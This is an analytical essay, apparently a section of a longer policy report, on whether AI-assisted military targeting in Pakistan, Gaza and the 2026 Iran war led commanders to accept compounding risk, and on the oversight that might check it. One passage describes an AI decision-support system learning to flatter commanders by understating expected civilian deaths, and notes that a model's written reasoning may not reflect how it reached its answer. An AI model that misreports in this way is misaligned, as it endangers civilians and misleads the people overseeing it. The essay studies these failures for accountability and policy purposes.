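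A dispute with Pakistan also interrupted the campaign. After NATO forces killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan's army chief ordered his troops to shoot down American drones, and the CIA paused its strikes for about two months. The United States then resumed the strikes despite the order, but carried out fewer in 2012 than in 2011. These events do not make clear whether the United States had become more or less willing to risk a clash with Pakistan.

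New America gives several other reasons for the decline. The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan in 2010 and 15,000 in 2018, so it needed fewer strikes to protect them. Pakistan's own army drove many militants across the border, and the survivors of al-Qaeda's network often left for Syria. Mir finds in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that the strikes themselves weakened the groups they targeted. If so, successful strikes reduced the number of later missions by leaving fewer targets, regardless of how they affected the risk officials would accept on each mission.

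The campaign did not run away over its fourteen years, but the later fall doesn't rule out feedback during the early rise.

### Gaza: many more targets

According to Arab News, the Israeli military has used several systems in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender, that search surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases to propose targets. Analysts who used to produce about 50 targets a year could reportedly produce as many as 100 a day.

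This is a 730-fold increase as a yearly rate, but it compares ordinary years with the busiest days of a war. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave both figures before the war that began in October 2023. He was describing the fighting of May 2021, so the supply of targets had jumped more than two years before that war. Listing a target doesn't mean it was struck, and more strikes at the same risk per strike would make risk accumulate rather than compound.

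Gospel mainly proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in 2024. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises +972's report that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it made errors as much as 10% of the time. According to +972, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The military allowed officers to rely on Lavender's lists after that check, about two weeks into the war.

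The officers also said that in the first weeks, an attack on a junior fighter was allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and that commanders sometimes approved more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior one.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviewers had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

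### Who set the thresholds

A system that rates people does not determine how many of them a military will attack. Commanders do that when they choose a cut-off score. In this invented example, the software and its ratings are the same in every row:

| Cut-off score | People marked | Of whom wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 85 | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 70 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |

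A commander who lowers the cut-off from 95 to 70 gets twenty times as many targets and a hundred times as many mistakes. An error rate of 10% may therefore depend as much on the cut-off as on the quality of the software.

The limit on bystanders can matter even more. If the software is wrong about one target in ten, misidentification adds an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike, because the person it wrongly marked is a civilian too. Raising the limit on bystander deaths from five to 20 allows up to 15 more per strike. (The calculation leaves out another cost of the errors, which is that every death in a mistaken strike is for nothing.)

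The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the Israeli military had raised its limit in this way. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians in a strike, and only rarely ten or more. An order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said that its conduct remained lawful.

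This is strong evidence that accepted risk rose, because it concerns the limit itself. But the rise came immediately, before officers could have had a run of successful strikes in this war, and the attack explains it better than any new software does. In early November, according to the same report, the military halved the number of civilians it would endanger in strikes on some low-ranking fighters, though its rules remained looser than before the war. One large rise followed by a partial reduction fits the view that commanders set the level of risk.

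AI may still have made the order more deadly, because a looser limit on civilian deaths per target causes more deaths when there are more targets. A limit of 20 allows up to 4,000 deaths across 200 targets, compared with 400 across 20 targets. AI may also have made the order easier to give. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told Arab News that AI can obscure people's sense of responsibility for mistakes and so make them more willing to use force. This effect would raise *a*, but Schwarz offers no measurement of it from Gaza.

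The decision to rely on Lavender's lists after a test comes closer to feedback, because a good result apparently led to less checking. Risk would have begun to compound if officers had then treated apparently successful strikes as a reason to lower the cut-off or raise the limit again. The published accounts do not explain later changes in enough detail to show whether this happened.

### The first day of the war with Iran

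The United States struck 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran, 28 February 2026, and Maven helped coordinate the strikes, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some of these processes to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

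Striking one target every 86 seconds shows that the United States could carry out a great many strikes at once, but not how carefully people had reviewed the targets. A military can prepare for the first day of a war over weeks or months, so people may have spent longer than 86 seconds choosing each target. Even if staff had checked every target that same day and spent an hour on each, 42 people working around the clock could have done it.

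A single day can't show a trend either. The later weeks are more relevant because commanders have by then worked through their prepared list and demand new targets. If accepted risk were compounding, targets approved in the fourth week would have weaker evidence behind them, or more civilians nearby, than targets approved in the third week under the same orders. The United States has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

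Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern applies even if accepted risk never rises, because a commander who approves a thousand strikes under the same risk limit can still miss a mistake in one of them.

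### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arab News reports at least 168 dead, most of them children, and Keating reports more than 150, also mostly children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that the attack killed 120 children. These figures could all be right, because the last one counts only children.

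The likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, to which Keating attributes the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says investigators found that staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that some of the military's systems did not exchange information.

The United States has not disclosed whether AI played a part in the strike. Maven could have recommended the building based on the old data. Staff could also have put it on a list years earlier without AI, and the software might only have passed the entry along. People may also have checked the list less thoroughly because they trusted the system or had too many targets to review.

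Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three people. US databases still gave the embassy's old address. AI could prevent some of these errors by comparing records that no analyst has time to read, and Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its information. But AI could also spread an old error faster if every system copies from the same database.

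The Minab strike is poor evidence for compounding within the war because it happened on the first day, before any run of successes could have made officers careless. They might have become careless during earlier operations or exercises, but showing that would require evidence from those years. Accumulation could explain the strike even if standards had not loosened.

One known error is also weak evidence of how common such errors were. Even if Minab was the only mistake of its kind among the 1,000 targets, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 40,000 to one in 180. Other mistakes that day may have gone unreported, which would make the rate higher.

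### A Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

The third part of mission risk is the chance of a wider conflict. The most relevant recent case is the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen first reported it for CNN on 18 September 2026, relying on unnamed sources. Other outlets' accounts mostly repeat theirs, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

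Ynetnews gives a detailed summary of what CNN's sources described:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
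4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the error and called the operation off.

The third step may have done as much harm as the second. An officer who reads a claim in a chatbot's answer has some reason to doubt it, but the same claim in the usual report format looks like the work of trained analysts. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

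The summaries disagree on how many sources described preparations to board the ship. Ynetnews attributes both the aircraft and the preparations for boarding to four sources. The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says four sources described a move to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that US Central Command did not immediately respond.

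One source said the report "almost started a war". That is a judgment about how China would have reacted. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia eventually found no such chemicals on board. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war could have gone much worse, especially if the crew had resisted.

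The Yinhe incident also shows that analysts could be wrong about a ship's cargo without using a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and harder to see the sources. Keating calls the chatbot case a textbook example of automation bias.

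The near miss does not necessarily show that commanders had become willing to accept more risk. Stopping a shipment of nuclear weapons parts is important enough that officers might have approved the same operation years earlier, based on a report written by a person. In that case, the chatbot's error would have made the mission look more valuable than it was, but the limit on acceptable risk would not have changed. Showing that the limit had risen would require an earlier case in which officers had equally alarming intelligence about a rival's ship but decided that boarding it was too dangerous.

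One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error. More errors would be unsurprising, given how quickly the number of users has grown. According to TechRadar, people entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil within five months, but most of its use is routine, so dividing near misses by prompts would understate the danger. A more useful measure would be the share of intelligence reports written with AI that were false.

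### The war, the orders and the enemy

While reliance on machines was changing in these campaigns, the fighting also became more or less intense, leaders changed the rules, and the enemy moved or adapted. Comparing places where only some of these things changed can help separate their effects.

The White House (2017) replaced Obama's rules for counterterrorism operations with new ones that applied wherever the United States carried out such operations, and Defense Priorities reports that President Trump gave commanders and CIA operatives more control. The United States had much the same drones in Somalia and Pakistan, but only Somalia saw a sharp increase. New America counted 34 operations there in 2017, more than twice the previous record. Strikes in Pakistan stayed low, with 12 in 2017 and the first half of 2018 compared with 13 in 2015 and 2016.

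The most obvious difference is the number of targets. Al-Shabaab had several thousand fighters in Somalia, whereas few targets remained in Pakistan, so looser rules and available drones would not lead to more strikes there.

The Yemen figures are harder to interpret. US Central Command announced at least 120 strikes there in 2017, more than double the previous record in New America's count, 56 in 2012. But New America could find reports of only 48 operations in 2017, which by its own method would be a decrease. The apparent increase may therefore reflect a change in what the US government disclosed rather than in how many strikes it carried out.

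A pause in a war would help to show whether accepted risk rose because of the intensity of the fighting or because of feedback. Imagine that a force accepts up to two expected civilian deaths per strike before a war and six by the time of a ceasefire. A year later, fighting of similar intensity resumes under the original orders. If the force starts again at two and takes just as long to reach six, the pressure of combat probably explains the rise. If it starts at six, the earlier increase has carried over. The comparison requires a similar enemy both times, because an enemy that had moved into cities during the pause would make every strike more dangerous to civilians.

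None of this isolates the effect of AI. That would require comparing two similar units in the same war, with the same orders, when only one had the software. A difference in the risk they approved would suggest that the software had an effect. It would suggest compounding if the difference kept growing because each increase in accepted risk led to the next.

### Records that would reveal compounding

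A military could look for compounding by tracking four measures alongside its monthly number of strikes: the time staff spend reviewing each target, the lowest rank that can approve a strike, the limit on expected civilian deaths, and near misses per thousand missions. The invented figures below show four months of each.

| Monthly record | Accumulation | One rise | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
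| Strikes | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 100 throughout | 100 throughout |
| Minutes of review per target | 20 throughout | 20, 10, 10, 10 | 20, 18, 14, 6 |
| Lowest rank that can approve | colonel throughout | colonel, then major | colonel, major, captain, lieutenant |
| Limit on expected civilian deaths | 2 throughout | 2, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 5, 9 |
| Near misses per 1,000 missions | 5 throughout | 5, 10, 10, 10 | 5, 7, 11, 19 |

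The compounding column shows the runaway case. If each increase were instead half the previous one, the civilian-harm limit would go from 2 to 3, 3.5 and then 3.75. That pattern would be hard to distinguish from a single increase that units were slow to put into practice.

Software can easily log review time, but the results can be misread. A fall from 20 minutes to 10 might mean that staff have stopped checking, or that the system now finds the right images for them. Investigators could tell which by inserting known mistakes into the queue and seeing whether staff still catch as many.

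Written orders usually state the rank of whoever approves a strike, so historians can often recover it later. Israel's order of October 2023 gave this authority to mid-ranking officers, and Trump's changes moved decisions closer to the field. But lower-ranking officers don't always accept more risk, and they may know the area better. The record is most useful when it also includes how often each rank refuses a strike.

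The civilian-harm limit is the closest thing to a direct measure of accepted risk to civilians, but it depends on accurate estimates. If software begins to predict two deaths for strikes that kill six, the written limit can stay at two while the real limit rises to six. Investigators would have to compare the predictions with the deaths they later found on the ground. They would also need the requests that commanders rejected, because a limit of nine has no effect if nobody ever asks for more than two. They would need a separate record of the risk of a wider conflict, such as how close to a rival's forces commanders allowed their units to go.

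Near misses are the hardest to count. At 100 missions a month, a rate of five near misses per thousand missions produces only one every two months, and even 19 per thousand produces about two a month, so chance could hide the trend for most of a year. The count also rises when people look harder. A command that discovers three false reports after introducing better checks may be safer than one that discovers none. An outside team would therefore need to examine a random sample of missions every month with the same method, including missions recorded as successes.

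## Whether errors lead militaries to pull back

Monthly counts of near misses reduce risk only if commanders act on them. After an error, a military might discipline someone, fix the software, tighten a rule or stop using the tool. The choice matters because risk compounds only if the pressure to take more risk is stronger than the correction.

In the model of a single military, accepted risk in each round is *b* times the previous round's level, plus *a*. The table compares three corrections made after accepted risk has reached 10, when *a* is 1 and *b* is either 0.9 or 1.1.

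| Correction | b = 0.9, after 10 rounds | b = 0.9, long run | b = 1.1, after 10 rounds | b = 1.1, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 42 | no limit |
| Cut accepted risk to 5, once | 8.3 | 10 | 29 | no limit |
| Halve *a* | 6.7 | 5 | 34 | no limit |
| Lower *b* by 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |

A scandal that makes commanders cautious for a month is a one-off cut, and its effect fades. Better software or a stricter rule usually lowers *a*, which helps permanently but only slows a runaway. Stopping a runaway requires a lower *b*, so officers have to respond differently to their own record, for example by comparing each request with the original limit instead of with last month's practice.

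### More checks after Minab, and more users

The strike on the school in Minab began with a record that nobody had updated. According to The Decoder, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but the analyst's tool wasn't linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

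The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* relays Bloomberg's account of what changed afterwards. Palantir worked with US Central Command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to modify the software in dozens of ways. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also brought in more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

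These changes to checking should make a strike on the wrong building less likely, which lowers *a*. They could also lower *b* if headquarters kept count of the flags, because each school the software caught would be recorded as a near miss in what otherwise looked like a run without errors. But staff who know that the software has re-checked a target may look less carefully themselves, which could raise *b*. The published accounts give no figures on how many errors the new checks catch.

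Maven still can't correct the official database. If an analyst drops a target because of a flag and nobody changes the entry, the same building can appear on the next list.

Central Command could test the changes by running the new version on its target list from the first day of the war. The number of false alarms would matter as much as whether the software flagged the school. If it flagged the school and 5% of the other 999 targets, analysts would have about 51 to examine. At 30%, they would have about 300 and might start to approve them with little scrutiny.

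People familiar with the strike disagree about what went wrong. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, says that Pentagon investigators found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds compressed timelines to these causes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blame the people who compiled and reviewed the target lists. They say that the compound was probably on a list Central Command had built over decades, that a web search could have revealed the school, and that the remedy is more AI.

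Both accounts start from the same outdated record, but they disagree about whether the software and the pace of the campaign discouraged people from checking it again. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site, and retired general David Petraeus's view that a person made the final decision. Both claims could be true, and neither establishes how carefully that person checked the site.

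The military did not respond by using AI less. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands, including the reserve. Previously, only selected units had access, through one classified network (announcement relayed by UA.News, *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*). Each strike may have become safer, but total risk can still rise if many more units use the system to plan strikes.

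It is also unclear whether wider use of AI makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. But AI may not have caused the increase. The White House loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon started Project Maven, and looser rules alone could have led to more deaths.

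### Inquiries that arrive late

An investigation can lead to consequences for those responsible for an error, and other units can learn from it what to stop doing. The Pentagon began its inquiry into the Minab strike in March 2026. By October, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. No release had been reported by early December. The military also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

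Delay matters more in a loop than for a single mistake. Suppose commanders reset their limits every month, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 1.1. In the nine months from March to December, accepted risk would rise from 1 to about 16 before anyone outside the inquiry learned its lessons. This example overstates the harm from secrecy, since Central Command changed Maven without waiting for publication. But other commands and allies can't learn from a report they haven't seen. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

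The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report within 30 days of finishing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release, along with other civilian-harm investigations. But the Pentagon decides when the report is finished, so it could delay the House deadline.

More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about what they called a continued pattern of civilian casualties. In one recent case, a strike on 1 September killed five civilians at or near a wedding in the Iranian port town of Kuhestak. The United States said it had meant to hit a communications tower. Vice President JD Vance promised an investigation, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no indication that one was under way. It is unknown whether AI played any part.

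A military that loses its own soldiers won't necessarily learn more or conduct a useful inquiry. In a case where AI was not at issue, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, describes a heavily redacted Army report of nearly 400 pages. The report concludes that the Army made every effort to protect the soldiers, though soldiers had told investigators of their concerns about the port's security. It offers little guidance on preventing another such attack.

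After CNN reported the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, the senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access to investigate that incident and Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, in which they demand standards strict enough to keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence report that the government circulates. They were most concerned about reports that could prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The letter is only a request so far, but if the Pentagon adopted such standards, they would affect both how much people check AI output and how much they trust it.

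At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's House hearing of 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), witnesses asked whether human approval still amounts to control. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, who studies AI governance in Ukraine, said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person supervising several systems may lack the time or information to challenge any of them. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Audits could lower *b*, because they would show when one approval rested only on an earlier one. But the commission cannot legislate, so the hearing changed no rules.

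### The centre the Pentagon closed

In 2022, after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the creation of a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons from such cases and help commands apply them. Such an office can lower *b* because its staff apply a fixed standard rather than follow a unit's recent habits. The best evidence that outsiders help is the Joint Civilian Casualty Study in Afghanistan, which ended a cycle of incidents that the chain of command had failed to stop.

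*Our Military Needs Congress to Do Its Job*, published on the opinion site The Contrarian, cites ProPublica reporting that the Pentagon dissolved the centre as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. The article blames the closure for the deaths in Minab. That link is hard to establish, because the analyst's note went astray in 2019, before the centre existed, and the error persisted while the centre was open. The centre's staff might still have caught the error in a final review.

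The same article quotes an account of other changes, including a lower level of authority required to approve lethal force, broader categories of targets and the firing of inspectors general. The firings are relevant to the senators' request because the senators want inspectors general to do the investigating.

Some of the work goes on. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, with technical experts and some foreign allies. But a symposium has no authority to block a strike or reopen a case. The centre's short life also resembles that of NASA's safety reforms after Challenger, which weakened once the disaster was some years past. If a correction depends on one secretary's priorities, it will end when those priorities change.

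### A directive for weapons, not advice

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as defending a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack. Both reviews happen before the weapon enters service, so they can lower *a* but can't detect later changes in what commanders approve.

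In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They say policymakers have paid this software less attention because a person still makes the decision. But the software shapes the choice before that person sees it. The directive does cover software built into a weapon to point out targets to its operator, but not a platform such as Maven, which runs on a headquarters' computers.

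One failure on their list could cause a feedback loop by itself. An AI system may learn to tell its users what they want to hear, for instance by playing down civilian deaths when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Suppose a military trains each new version on strikes that commanders approved. Commanders are more likely to approve strikes with low estimates, so the next version learns to make lower ones. The true number of expected deaths then rises while the written limit stays at two. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that such failures have appeared in experiments with advanced models and could plausibly occur in military use, but they don't claim that this one has occurred there.

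They would extend the directive in several ways:

- The chain of command would name one person as accountable for each attack in which AI helped to choose the target or recommended force.
- Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting.
- The military would keep logs, along with the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- Lawyers would review the software as they review a weapon.

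Naming one person as responsible gives that person more to lose from a careless approval in every round, so it could lower *b*. It could also leave a junior officer with the blame for a flaw that nobody could have spotted in the time available. Logs make audits possible, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so the memo also recommends research and purchasing standards to make that reasoning more faithful.

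Reviewing every target would slow targeting as well as add checks, and it would take a lot of staff time. If staff spent 20 minutes on a target at each of three stages, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift. The 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process would take 625 people. A headquarters would have to spend much of the labour it had saved on review or attack fewer targets, which would itself limit accumulation.

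Even with these additions, the directive might not have saved the school, because a careful reviewer who consulted the official database would have found it listed as a military site. To catch such an error, the review has to include a source that doesn't copy from that database, such as a recent satellite image.

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command around the beginning of October 2026 to oversee the deployment of drones and AI (Keating). A single command could help if it collected reports of failures from every service and had the power to withdraw a faulty system. It could also speed up deployment and so raise *a*. The announcement is poor evidence of a pull-back, even though it came within weeks of the reports about Maven and the Chinese ship, because the command's stated purpose is to field these systems.

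### Promises between states

A state that fears a rival will be reluctant to slow down alone, so some corrections have to apply to both sides. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, had nearly 60 endorsements by October 2024. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should teach personnel the limits of these systems to reduce automation bias, or excessive trust in the systems. The West Point experiment gives limited support to the idea that training helps.

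The declaration isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia was among its endorsers, so it does little to weaken rivals' reactions to each other, which Richardson's equations represent as *k* and *l*.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons do include the major military powers. Under their provisional text of May 2025, states are to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The phrase "as much as possible" lets each state judge what is possible, and because the talks work by consensus, one government can block stronger wording. Like the American directive, the talks cover weapons but not decision-support systems.

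In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating traces the hope behind such promises to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and didn't pass it on. Keeping a person in charge slows the decision enough to leave time for doubt, but it doesn't control what information that person receives. In the Chinese ship case, people were involved at every step and were still preparing to board because of a false report. Neither government can inspect the other's launch procedures to check whether the promise is being kept.

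Axios reported that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, with further talks due by November. Such a channel could temper both sides' reactions. If American forces had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, quickly admitting that the intelligence was false might have persuaded Beijing that the boarding was a mistake, not a provocation. But a channel helps only if a government is willing to admit an embarrassing mistake and the other side believes the admission. Neither government has publicly shown that the new channel can work this way.

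### What caution costs

Pulling back can also lead to deaths. If software finds a missile launcher faster than people can, a force that switches it off may lose soldiers or civilians to missiles it could have stopped. A rival that notices the pause may choose that moment to attack. Hegseth's January strategy is based on this fear of moving too slowly.

Partial adoption also creates problems. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires on the software's recommendation, while the other waits for a person to review it. The strike comes late, aircraft waste fuel, and friendly troops may stay exposed longer than necessary. Kreps favors fast adoption, but with all units following the same rules for the software's confidence scores. A high score could permit immediate action, a middling one would require human review, and a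 low one would mean collecting more information.

Common thresholds would reduce confusion, but they would not have stopped the Minab strike, because confidence scores are least useful when the data behind them is wrong. The official record listed the building as a military site, so software that relied on that record could well have given it a high score.

The harm caused by taking longer to check depends on the target. Suppose an extra hour of checking on 100 strikes prevents two mistakes, each of which would have killed five civilians. If the targets are mobile launchers, and five escape during that hour and are later used to kill three people each, the check saves ten lives but leads to fifteen deaths. If the targets are buildings, none escape and the check saves ten lives. The argument for speed is therefore strong for missile defence and moving launchers, and weak for a building that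 has been on a target list for years.

A force at war can also give up a tool that its troops like. Ukrainian soldiers came to rely on Telegram, a messaging app, to coordinate in the field. In September 2024 their government banned it from state-issued devices because Russia could use it to track movements and aim missiles. The case counts against the view that a military under attack never pulls back, although Telegram is easier to replace than a targeting system and the danger came from the enemy rather than from the app's own mistakes. There is less evidence for the claim that caution invites attack, since none of these accounts describes a rival that struck because it knew its opponent had slowed down.

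### When a near miss becomes a warning

Officials stopped the operation against the Chinese ship, but only after the false report had led to a plan for an armed boarding. A commander could still reasonably say that the checks worked. Keating notes that nobody outside knows how the error was discovered. A routine check that caught this error will probably catch others, but if it was found only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may get through.

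The point at which an error is caught shows how close it came to causing harm. Suppose a report passes through three independent checks, each of which catches 80% of false claims. Of 1,000 false reports, the first check stops 800, the second 160 and the third 32, and eight get through. An error that reaches the last check therefore has a one-in-five chance of getting through, compared with less than one in a hundred before the first check. A headquarters that records only that errors were caught, and not where, loses this information.

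People can also draw different lessons from the same disaster. Kahn and colleagues present the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of a crew disregarding a system that was right. Kreps says that the Aegis system misidentified the airliner, but that investigators found it had performed as designed while its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. A military could conclude from the first account that crews should trust the system more, and from the second that they should train for confusing situations. A record of what the screens showed and what each person did with that information would narrow the dispute.

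Reporting rules would help staff treat a near miss as a warning. The military would have to define a near miss in advance, for example as any false AI output that reaches an operational plan. Otherwise the unit involved could decide afterwards that nothing happened. Each report would list every check that failed to catch the error and record whether a procedure or luck stopped it. Kreps proposes attaching the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence to every AI-assisted recommendation, which would let investigators reconstruct how the error got through. Units would also report any use of unapproved tools, since a public chatbot leaves no such record.

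People won't report their own mistakes if doing so ends their careers. To address this in American civil aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, and NASA removes the names before it shares the lesson. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Secrecy would make a military version harder to run, because a report about a false intercept may be classified. Cleared staff outside the chain of command could still read it.

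The rules would lower *b* only if a report affected the next approval. A headquarters could count each error that reached the last check as a fifth of a failure, and return to its original limits whenever the total reached one. Five such errors would then make the next mission harder to approve, even though the last check had caught them all. Commanders could raise the limits again after outside staff confirmed that the problems were fixed.
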